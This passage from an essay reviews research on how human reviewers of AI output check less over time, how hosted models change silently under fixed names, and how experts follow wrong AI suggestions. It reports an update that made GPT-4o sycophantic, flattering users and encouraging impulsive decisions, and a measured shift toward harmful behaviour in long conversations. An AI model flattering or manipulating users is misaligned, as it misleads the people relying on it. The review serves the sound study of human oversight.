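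The courts did catch these errors, but the signature contributed little. The airline's lawyers looked up the cases because they wanted to win, and the judge could easily confirm what they reported. A legal opponent has a strong motive to find mistakes, and the clinic's patients have no such reviewer on their side. The second check worked after the first had failed, which supports Green's preference for designing the whole institution.

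### Does a duty to review improve detection?

Experiments offer little encouragement to anyone who hopes that a duty will change behaviour by itself. Neither an order to verify nor a second person's presence reliably helped Skitka's students, and the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable did not do significantly better either. (Skitka's pairs worked side by side, though, while the AI Act requires two *separate* confirmations of a biometric match.)

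These results may understate what the law can do, because a student in a simulator cannot lose her licence. Legal duties also affect employers. A hospital that expects an inspector to ask how much time its reviewers have may hire another nurse, and its reviewers may then check more, even if they have not read Article 26. The experiments did not test the effect of regulating through employers, which seems to me the more promising approach.

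A duty of human review can also be worth having even if it only assigns responsibility. An injured patient needs someone to answer for the harm, and an employer that expects to pay has a reason to choose a better tool. But the law has to hold the right party responsible. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) observes that the AI Act does not settle whether responsibility falls on a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation, the developer or the hospital. If courts assign it to whoever signed off on the decision, that will usually be the doctor.

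To show that a legal duty improved detection, a study would have to count the errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers can earn more training certificates, sign more forms and override more outputs without catching more errors. A more direct method is to use *seeded errors*, known errors that an organisation places in the work to see whether reviewers find them. Suppose a hospital seeds 100 wrong outputs before the duty applies and its reviewers catch 40. If they catch 45 of another 100 a year later, the difference could easily be due to chance, whereas a rise to 60 probably would not be. The hospital would also have to count the correct outputs that reviewers changed, since reviewers who reject more of everything will also catch more errors.

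Even a jump from 40 to 60 could have another cause, such as a new screen or a scandal in the news. The EU's two deadlines could help rule this out. From December 2027 to August 2028, the duties will apply to the uses in Annex III but not yet to AI in regulated products. If detection improved only in the first group during those eight months, and in the second group only after August 2028, the law would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because a recruiter and a radiologist do different work. Some organisations will also prepare early, so researchers would need to start measuring well before December 2027. They would also need to continue long enough to see whether reviewers who improved at first went back to skimming.

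## Whether reviewers know that they are checking less

A nurse who decides to stop opening records for routine replies can tell her manager that she has stopped. If her attention has drifted instead, she may sincerely believe that she still opens them. Asking whether reviewers know they are checking less is therefore one way to tell a choice from a lapse. The test is imperfect, though. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people subconsciously weigh the effort of checking, and if so, a reviewer could also choose to check less without noticing.

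The nurse may know that she opened only five of this week's 50 records and still wrongly think that the other 45 drafts were safe. Recent studies of programmers, who now review large amounts of code written by AI agents, suggest that people are better at judging how much they checked than what they missed.

### Noticing at the time and noticing afterwards

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, four of them working professionals and the rest students. Several had reduced their checking on purpose. One said they examined the tool's work at first and handed more over once it was clearly doing a good job, much as the checking rule recommends. Another used low-stakes output largely as it was but would not do that with important work. A third knew that checking less was a bad habit and called it "more of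 a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

Other participants realised later that they had been checking less. One said that when very busy they might not even realise they had stopped thinking about the output. Another carried on until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The same person could deliberately leave the thinking to the AI on one task and do so without noticing on the next, so the interviews don't support dividing people into two types.

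People who build AI systems give similar accounts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who knows that he checks less and wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes an Anthropic employee who finds out on days when everything breaks, and then realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

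Interviews can't establish which experience is more common. Dissanayake and colleagues described reduced checking to their participants before asking for examples, which encourages people to produce some. People can also recount only the lapses they eventually discovered. A nurse who sent a wrong reply and never learned of the error couldn't report it, so interviews probably make reviewers look more aware than they are.

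### Confident programmers who missed the defect

To compare what people believed with what they did, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with an error that failed an automatic check, and one with a silent defect that passed it. The researchers told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

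One function added up a member's charges. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero, but the supplied example did not include this case.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to go beyond the automatic check in the second round, and did so in over 90% of tasks in both. But they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, apparently because they chose better tests and read the results more carefully. Some of this improvement may be specific to the experiment. One participant concluded from the results that the questions might contain a trap, and nurses, for example, rarely get this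 kind of feedback at work.

The rates also depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved the refund defect in 9 of 12 tasks, but they resolved the timetable defect, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes, in only 1 of 12. With a different six functions, the overall rate of 39% could easily have been much higher or lower. Confidence varied far less, averaging 4.5 out of 5 for the refund task and 4.1 for the timetable task.

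After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 silent defects that got through (79%), they gave a rating of 4 or 5. Participants who had resolved the defect were only slightly more confident than those who had not, averaging 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second.

The 79% is not the chance that a confident reviewer was wrong. Overall, participants failed to resolve 43 of 71 silent defects, or 61%. If confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome, about 61% of high-confidence solutions were also defective. A manager who sent only low-confidence solutions to a second reviewer would then catch few of the defective ones, because participants would have been confident in most of them.

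Participants had a better idea of their own effort. When asked how thoroughly they had checked, they averaged 4.14 for silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings reflected actual behavior, since people also rated themselves higher on tasks where they spent longer than usual and ran the code more often. But participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, and someone who had just found and repaired a defect would naturally remember being thorough. Repairs also accounted for part of the difference in time, which averaged 10.8 minutes for caught defects and 5.8 for missed ones.

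Neither view fully explains this pattern. If attention fails without people noticing, they should not be able to tell their careful reviews from their hasty ones. The cost-benefit view better explains why participants could, and one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve more effort. But a person who knowingly accepts a risk should be less sure of the result, unless she thinks errors are rare. Most participants had missed a silent defect in the first round and then seen their results, so by the second round they had reason to think errors were not rare. Their average confidence on these tasks still fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Better detection justified part of that confidence, but participants still missed about half of the defects.

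Many participants also thought their checks were stronger than they were. In 23 of the 71 tasks, they did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realize what the output meant. These participants were making an effort and had not decided to take a risk, but they were wrong about what their checks could find. Neither more effort nor a better estimate of the agent's error rate would have corrected that mistake.

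A supervisor watching the participants would also have struggled to notice. Across 21 measures of typing and cursor movement, the amount of activity did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, against 43% for the others), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and eye movements were not reliable signs either.

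Visible failures seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). This is the study's most striking result but also its weakest, because only six people supplied the 11 tasks. If they had resolved two more defects, the rate would have been 27%, about the same as for the whole first round. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but only two of the tasks appeared in both groups. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

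It also seems to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier finding that trust recovers slowly after a failure. But trust and scrutiny may return to their earlier levels at different speeds. If so, a reviewer could still remember the last failure and believe she is being careful when she is already checking as little as she did before it.

### Is high confidence a sign of slackening?

People can be just as confident about an unfamiliar judgement, so the programmers' confidence may not come from a run of good experiences with AI. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge a series of AI-generated *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Each programmer decided whether each assertion correctly described a short function. Half of the assertions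 were wrong.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Those who accepted a wrong assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for those who spotted one. Yet their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. An explanation that left out part of what the assertion tested made programmers more confident than no explanation (4.25 against 3.99) but no more accurate.

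Nobody in this experiment had spent months reviewing good drafts, and half of what they saw was bad, so their overconfidence cannot show that they were checking less than they used to. The same is true of the 79% in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. High confidence explains why someone who has started to skim sees no reason to stop, but only repeated measurements of the same people can show that they have started skimming.

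Reviewers may also reveal more doubt when asked whether they agree with a particular output than when asked whether they are confident in their finished work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of a system of AI agents that judges teaching videos, with some planted errors. By a strict count, the experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. But when they rated how far they agreed with each output, they rated a planted error lower than a correct output 77% of the time, so they seem to have had doubts about errors that were counted as missed. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, though, so noticing a problem did not always lead them to act on it.

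### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

AI agents usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The reviewer is judging finished work, whereas an approval prompt comes before an agent acts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

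Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into deciles by the reviewer's experience at the time. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the least experienced decile and 42.4% in the most experienced. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most other reviews contained comments but no verdict. Comparing each person's early reviews with their late ones shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because these broader groups average out the extremes. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

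A person's thirtieth review comes later than their third, so the rise in approval could have come from something else that changed over those months, such as better agents. To separate experience from the date, Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both. They could do this because people review at an uneven pace, so someone who does 20 reviews in a week gains a lot of experience while the date barely changes. More experience went with more approval for 65% of the reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46%. But the typical reviewer had just 17 reviews, which is very few for separating two things that always increase together, so the pattern across the group deserves more weight than any one person's result.

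Agents might also have started to send easier work. Yu and colleagues found that the median number of lines changed stayed flat over the period, but the changes could still have become simpler, because a 40-line change may be trivial or very subtle.

The last comparison was with human-written code in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of agents' changes. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything. However, this comparison is by calendar month rather than by each reviewer's experience. If programmers had begun to give their easy jobs to agents, the remaining human-written changes would have been harder on average. A reviewer whose standards had stayed the same would then approve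 a larger share of agents' changes and a smaller share of human-written ones.

Yu and colleagues measured scrutiny by the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines of code. Between the first and tenth deciles, these fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The reviewers whose approval rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Meanwhile, the median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The records do not show how long anyone spent reading, and Yu and colleagues think the pull requests mostly sat in a queue.

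They conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits these results best. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. That doesn't follow, because under the checking rule a reviewer who finds fewer errors has good reason to inspect less. Reviewers also comment mostly on what they want changed, so if the code improved, they would approve more of it and write fewer comments even if they read every line.

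Comments are only a rough measure of how closely reviewers read. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests by agents, but they warn that a project's maintainers may have inspected the code without leaving a trace. Approvals can also mean different things. According to earlier research described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people who work on agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently. A reviewer who also wrote the agent's instructions may approve more of its work over time because she has learned what to ask for. She may also make fewer, better-targeted comments because she has learned where agents tend to go wrong.

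The simplest rival explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they did not measure code quality directly. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tracked acceptance over time in the same collection of pull requests. Acceptance rose steadily only for the agent Devin, from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. It stayed level for GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, though over only 11 or 12 weeks. Yet Yu and colleagues found that approval rose most among people reviewing Copilot's changes (9.1 points), while the 3.8-point rise for Devin could have been chance. If acceptance is any guide to quality, improvements in the agents don't explain the rise in approval well.

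Flat acceptance rates are a problem for the habituation account too. If reviewers in general were becoming careless, projects should have accepted a rising share of Copilot's changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) likewise found fairly stable acceptance across four successive stages of each project's use of agents. A steady supply of new reviewers could hide the effect by keeping average experience low, but nobody has shown that this happened.

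Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 accepted changes from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, so approving them more readily was not necessarily a mistake. Finding out whether the reviewers in the other study were right to relax would require comparing the bugs in changes they approved early with the bugs in those they approved late.

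Yu and colleagues used only records and did not ask the 400 reviewers whether they had noticed any change in themselves. "Habituation" is therefore their interpretation of what happened in the reviewers' minds, and a reviewer who had consciously decided to trust Copilot would leave much the same record.

### A company that doubled its output

Workload may explain more of the decline in checking than trust does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had more than tripled,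 but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread the same amount of attention over more work.

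Reviewers don't seem to place special trust in AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in leading open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. Part of such a fall comes from the growth in output itself. If a project's output triples and its reviewers write twice as many comments, comments per line drop by a third even though the reviewers are doing more.

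Some of the reduction in review at the software company was clearly the company's decision, not the reviewers'. Late in the period, it began to send pull requests through AI review and to approve some automatically. It is unknown whether the people who approved others without comment had read them. Managers tracked accepted pull requests per engineer, which rose throughout the period and did not show that reviewers were checking less.

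The share of the company's pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, stayed roughly flat and even declined slightly. If human reviewers had been catching many obvious faults, reverts should have jumped when written comments became half as common. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also gives some support to the suspicion that much of the earlier checking found little, although the AI reviewers may have caught faults that people no longer did.

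However, the number of faults can grow while the rate stays flat. Suppose the company once accepted 1,000 changes a month and reverted 20. If it now accepts 3,100 and reverts 62, the rate is still 2%, but customers run into about three times as many bad changes.

The revert rate also includes only the faults that somebody found. Suppose 4% of changes used to be bad and developers found and reverted half of them, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are now bad and developers find and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. This is especially a risk when people review less, because people who let a silent defect in through inattention can fail to find it later for the same reason.

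Developers may also repair a fault rather than undo the whole change. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were not disproportionately likely to submit a fix in the following two weeks. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not link a fix to the change that had made it necessary. They acknowledge that all these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

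The figures would have given a reviewer at this company little reason to worry that she had become careless. She could have counted the approvals she gave without comment to see exactly how much less she was writing, but to learn what she had missed, she would have needed someone to recheck a sample of those approvals for defects.

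## Whether users notice when the tool changes

A reviewer can rely on her early checks only while the tool stays the same. Providers often change hosted models and usually keep the same name. Users notice some of these changes, but they also complain about models that haven't changed.

### How a model changes under a fixed name

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Customers often request the model by an *alias*, a name that the company can point to a newer version at any time. Programs that requested "deepseek-chat" from the Chinese company DeepSeek received ten successive releases over nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

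OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company expected the update to be fairly subtle and so did not announce it proactively. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt it was slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday. Users noticed the change quickly because it was so blatant, but the trial suggests that people can prefer the worse version, in which case a provider that relies on their ratings will miss the problem.

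A provider can change the instructions and filters around a model, lower the default for how long the model works on a problem, or accidentally introduce a server fault. Two companies that offer the same model may also serve it differently. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

### Two versions of ChatGPT in 2023

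The best-known evidence of such changes is now three years old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. This was possible because OpenAI still offered both versions to programmers, but someone who used only the chatbot in June could no longer question the March version.

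A famous result in their first draft was that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts. The newsletter AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the draft tested only primes. It argued that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so the model's behaviour had changed but it had not lost an ability.

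The revised paper also includes 500 composite numbers. The March version got 84.0% of the full set right and the June version got 51.1%, while always answering "prime" would have scored 50%. The March version worked through the problem step by step, as the researchers had asked, in about 640 characters. The June version skipped the steps and usually answered in about four characters. It may still have been able to work through the problem, but that would not have helped a user who needed the right answer.

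GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% in March. A programmer who copied the code by hand would therefore have seen better results, even though a company whose software passed it on unchanged would have seen far more failures.

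On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% in the June version, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the June version got 8.2% of the questions newly wrong and 4.0% newly right, so the share of new errors was nearly twice the drop in the score.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent test that comes closer to an ordinary customer's experience. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises this line of research because none of the studies it reviews states how small a change its method could detect.

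### What providers disclose

In their August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall used 29 questions about disclosure to score nine companies that sell access to their own models. They relied on public documents and the access any programmer can get. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

All nine companies offered some model names that include a version or date, and eight kept a public log of changes. But the logs mostly announced new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing versions behaved. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed exactly which version was running it.

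Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested, and six had terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall don't think technical limits explain this. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the code can later check that she is getting an identical copy.

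One person did all the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence for it. A more important limit is that the scores measure disclosure, not how often companies change models silently, so a company with a low score may not have changed its models at all.

Five of the nine companies document a way for customers to keep using an exact version of a model. Unlike the nurses, the clinic's vendor could therefore have kept the old model for as long as its maker offered it, or at least told the clinic about the switch.

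### Who noticed that Claude had got worse

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its Claude models performed worse than they should have. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025. On 5 August, the company's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two more faults appeared during the same period, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

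Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the normal variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic deployed a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platform by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began.

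The early phase would have been nearly invisible to a small customer. At a rate of 0.8%, a clinic with 50 drafts a week would receive one affected draft every two and a half weeks on average. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. A nurse who complained might have found that nobody else had seen anything odd.

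The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns the company's coding agent in spring 2026. Three changes overlapped:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour |
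| New instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one of Anthropic's broader tests |

Users again noticed first, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that they described very different symptoms. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion fault had got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce.

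Anthropic explained the first of the three changes in a message inside the product. It later added notices to make the setting clearer, but most users stayed on the lower default. Some may have preferred the speed. Others may have read the notices and done nothing, so disclosure alone may not make people reconsider how they use a tool.

Both accounts come from the provider and concern changes that users eventually noticed. Nobody can write such an account of a decline that went unnoticed, so these cases make users look more observant than they are. Many of the people who complained were also programmers, whose work can fail visibly when the model's answers get worse, whereas a reply to a patient that omits a question about her cough causes no visible failure.

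### Five checks a week

Suppose the clinic's staff compare 5 of their 50 weekly drafts with the record, choosing them at random, and that each check finds any error in the draft. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the chance of seeing at least one in a week is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If the vendor's new model triples the error rate to 6%, the chance rises to

1 − 0.94⁵ = 26.6%.

Staff usually found nothing wrong before the change, and they would still find nothing wrong in nearly three weeks out of four. They would have a 29% chance of finding nothing for four weeks in a row. If each check caught only half of the errors, the weekly chance of finding an error would rise from 4.9% to just 14.1%.

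Finding an error would not be conclusive either, because the old model also made some. A nurse is 2.8 times as likely to find at least one error in a week with the worse model. If she had thought there was a one in ten chance that the tool had got worse, such a week should raise her estimate to about 24%. She might reasonably wait for a second error before calling the vendor. At a 6% error rate, finding two errors takes about 33 checks on average, or nearly seven weeks. By then, about 18 faulty drafts would have gone out unchecked, compared with six under the old model.

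Staff who checked all 50 drafts would see the average rise from four errors a month to twelve, which is hard to overlook. Those who had stopped checking would see none of the errors. The number of outputs checked also helps explain why Claude's users noticed a change, since thousands of people comparing complaints in public have far more outputs to go on than one clinic making five checks a week.

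### Voters who became harder to please

Complaints are a less reliable warning that a tool has got worse because people also complain when it hasn't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether people judge unchanged models more harshly over time, using records from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request and receive answers from two unnamed models. Visitors vote for one answer, call a tie or mark both as bad before learning the models' names.

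The researchers kept only votes where both models were fixed, either because the vendor had published a dated version that was not supposed to change or because the weights were public. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared each pair of models only with itself at different times, so weaker models joining the site could not produce a trend.

For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

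Chen, Zheng and Zhu then looked for explanations other than stricter voters. The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English requests, so harder questions do not seem to explain the rise. Unannounced changes to how companies ran the dated versions also seem unlikely to explain it, because the rise was even larger for pairs with public weights, at 2.12 points. Nor does the rise seem to come only from new people joining the site, since the same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. However, the records identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people who share a connection.

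The rankings provide the best clue to why the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in 2024. When voters did choose a winner that year, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend. If voters had become careless, they would have picked the stronger model less often. If one model in a pair had declined, it would have won fewer votes against the other. The researchers therefore conclude that people's standard for an acceptable answer rose as AI improved. The models on the site did get much better, and one drawn from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. But the overall share of "both are bad" votes was about 20% in both months.

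The researchers can't tell from the votes whether voters were applying a higher standard or looking more closely at the same answers, and they don't know what other AI tools each voter had used. The voters had also chosen to compare models, which most office workers never do.

Even so, the result makes complaints harder to interpret. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had enough votes to track 18 of the fixed models separately, and 17 would have appeared to be getting worse. A provider that receives more complaints may have made its model worse, or its customers may have tried a better one elsewhere. A reproducible example, such as a request that the tool handled well last month and handles badly now, is much stronger evidence than a user's feeling that the tool has declined.

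### Why voters may grow stricter and reviewers laxer

The voters grew stricter, while the GitHub reviewers, as they gained experience, approved more of the agents' changes. These findings seem to conflict, but the difference may come from the task. This is an inference, since neither study gave the same people both kinds of work.

An Arena visitor sees two answers side by side, so if only one includes a question about how long a cough has lasted, she can see that the other leaves it out. She can reject both with a single click, and nobody is waiting for her decision. A nurse at the clinic sees one draft, with nothing to remind her of what it omits. If she rejects it, she has to write the reply herself while the queue grows. The annotators in the emissions experiment likewise rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a replacement.

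One person could also become more critical of a tool's wording and worse at catching its errors. A nurse who uses a newer chatbot at home may start to complain that the clinic's drafts are stiff and wordy, yet miss more of the wrong doses because she still doesn't open the patient's record. The Arena votes are compatible with this, because visitors could reject an answer for its style without checking its content.

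### More accurate updates that mislead users

An update that makes an AI tool more accurate may still make the person and the AI perform worse together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied settings in which a person makes a decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. To decide well, the person has to learn where the AI tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong.

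Suppose the clinic's old model made errors in four drafts out of 100, all of them in replies about medicines. The nurses learned this, so they checked every reply about medicines and skimmed the rest, and no errors reached patients. The new model makes errors in only two drafts out of 100, but one is in an appointment reminder that tells a patient to eat breakfast before a fasting blood test. The nurses catch the other error but miss this one because they skim reminders. Errors reaching patients have therefore risen from zero to one in every 100 drafts, even though the tool makes half as many errors as before.

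Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* when it fits users' earlier experience of the AI. In tests on three high-stakes domains, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou similarly found that GPT-4 improved slightly on a set of visual puzzles between March and June 2023 but failed some it had previously solved.

Bansal and colleagues propose retraining a model with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Developers can adjust the penalty to trade some accuracy for compatibility with the old version. At the clinic, a developer might accept three errors in 100 drafts instead of two if all three were in replies about medicines, which the nurses still check. If the developer released the more accurate model instead, the clinic would need to know that appointment reminders could now contain errors.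 Telling the nurses only that accuracy had improved would give them a reason to check less.

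## Whether expertise, training and incentives protect against plausible errors

A nurse may still catch a bad AI draft because she knows enough medicine to see that it is wrong, even if she hasn't noticed that she is checking less or that the model has changed. Employers rely on this when they have qualified staff review AI output. They also teach staff about the limits of AI, and reward or penalise them for accuracy. In experiments, professional experience helped people resist wrong advice, as did pay combined with feedback, but many people still followed it. The evidence on training is weaker because the main trial had no untrained group.

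### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 means nothing looks abnormal and 5 means cancer is very likely. The grade guides whether a woman goes back to routine screening, returns early for another scan or has a biopsy. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade supposedly from a new AI product. The product did not exist, so the researchers could choose which suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the researchers made the first 10 suggestions right, to establish the tool's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

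Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right suggestions to their performance with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the 37-point drop among the very experienced group may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

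*Augmentation or erosion* also describes an eye-tracking study that included unaided readings. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These are omission errors by specialists, many of whom could find the same cancers without help. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong.

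### Why senior trainees resisted

A study of trainee radiologists had a more encouraging result. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested ten residents in their first three years and ten in their fourth or fifth, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident graded 15 invented cases and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening. Every case came with a statement of the form "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%" and a short interpretation. In about half the cases, the researchers had set the estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from the correct one.

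The table shows the share of correct grades in the mammography experiment and the share of correct recommendations among the residents.

| Readers | Share of advice that was wrong | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 30% | 81.3% | 24.8% |
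| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 30% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | About 50% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | About 50% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

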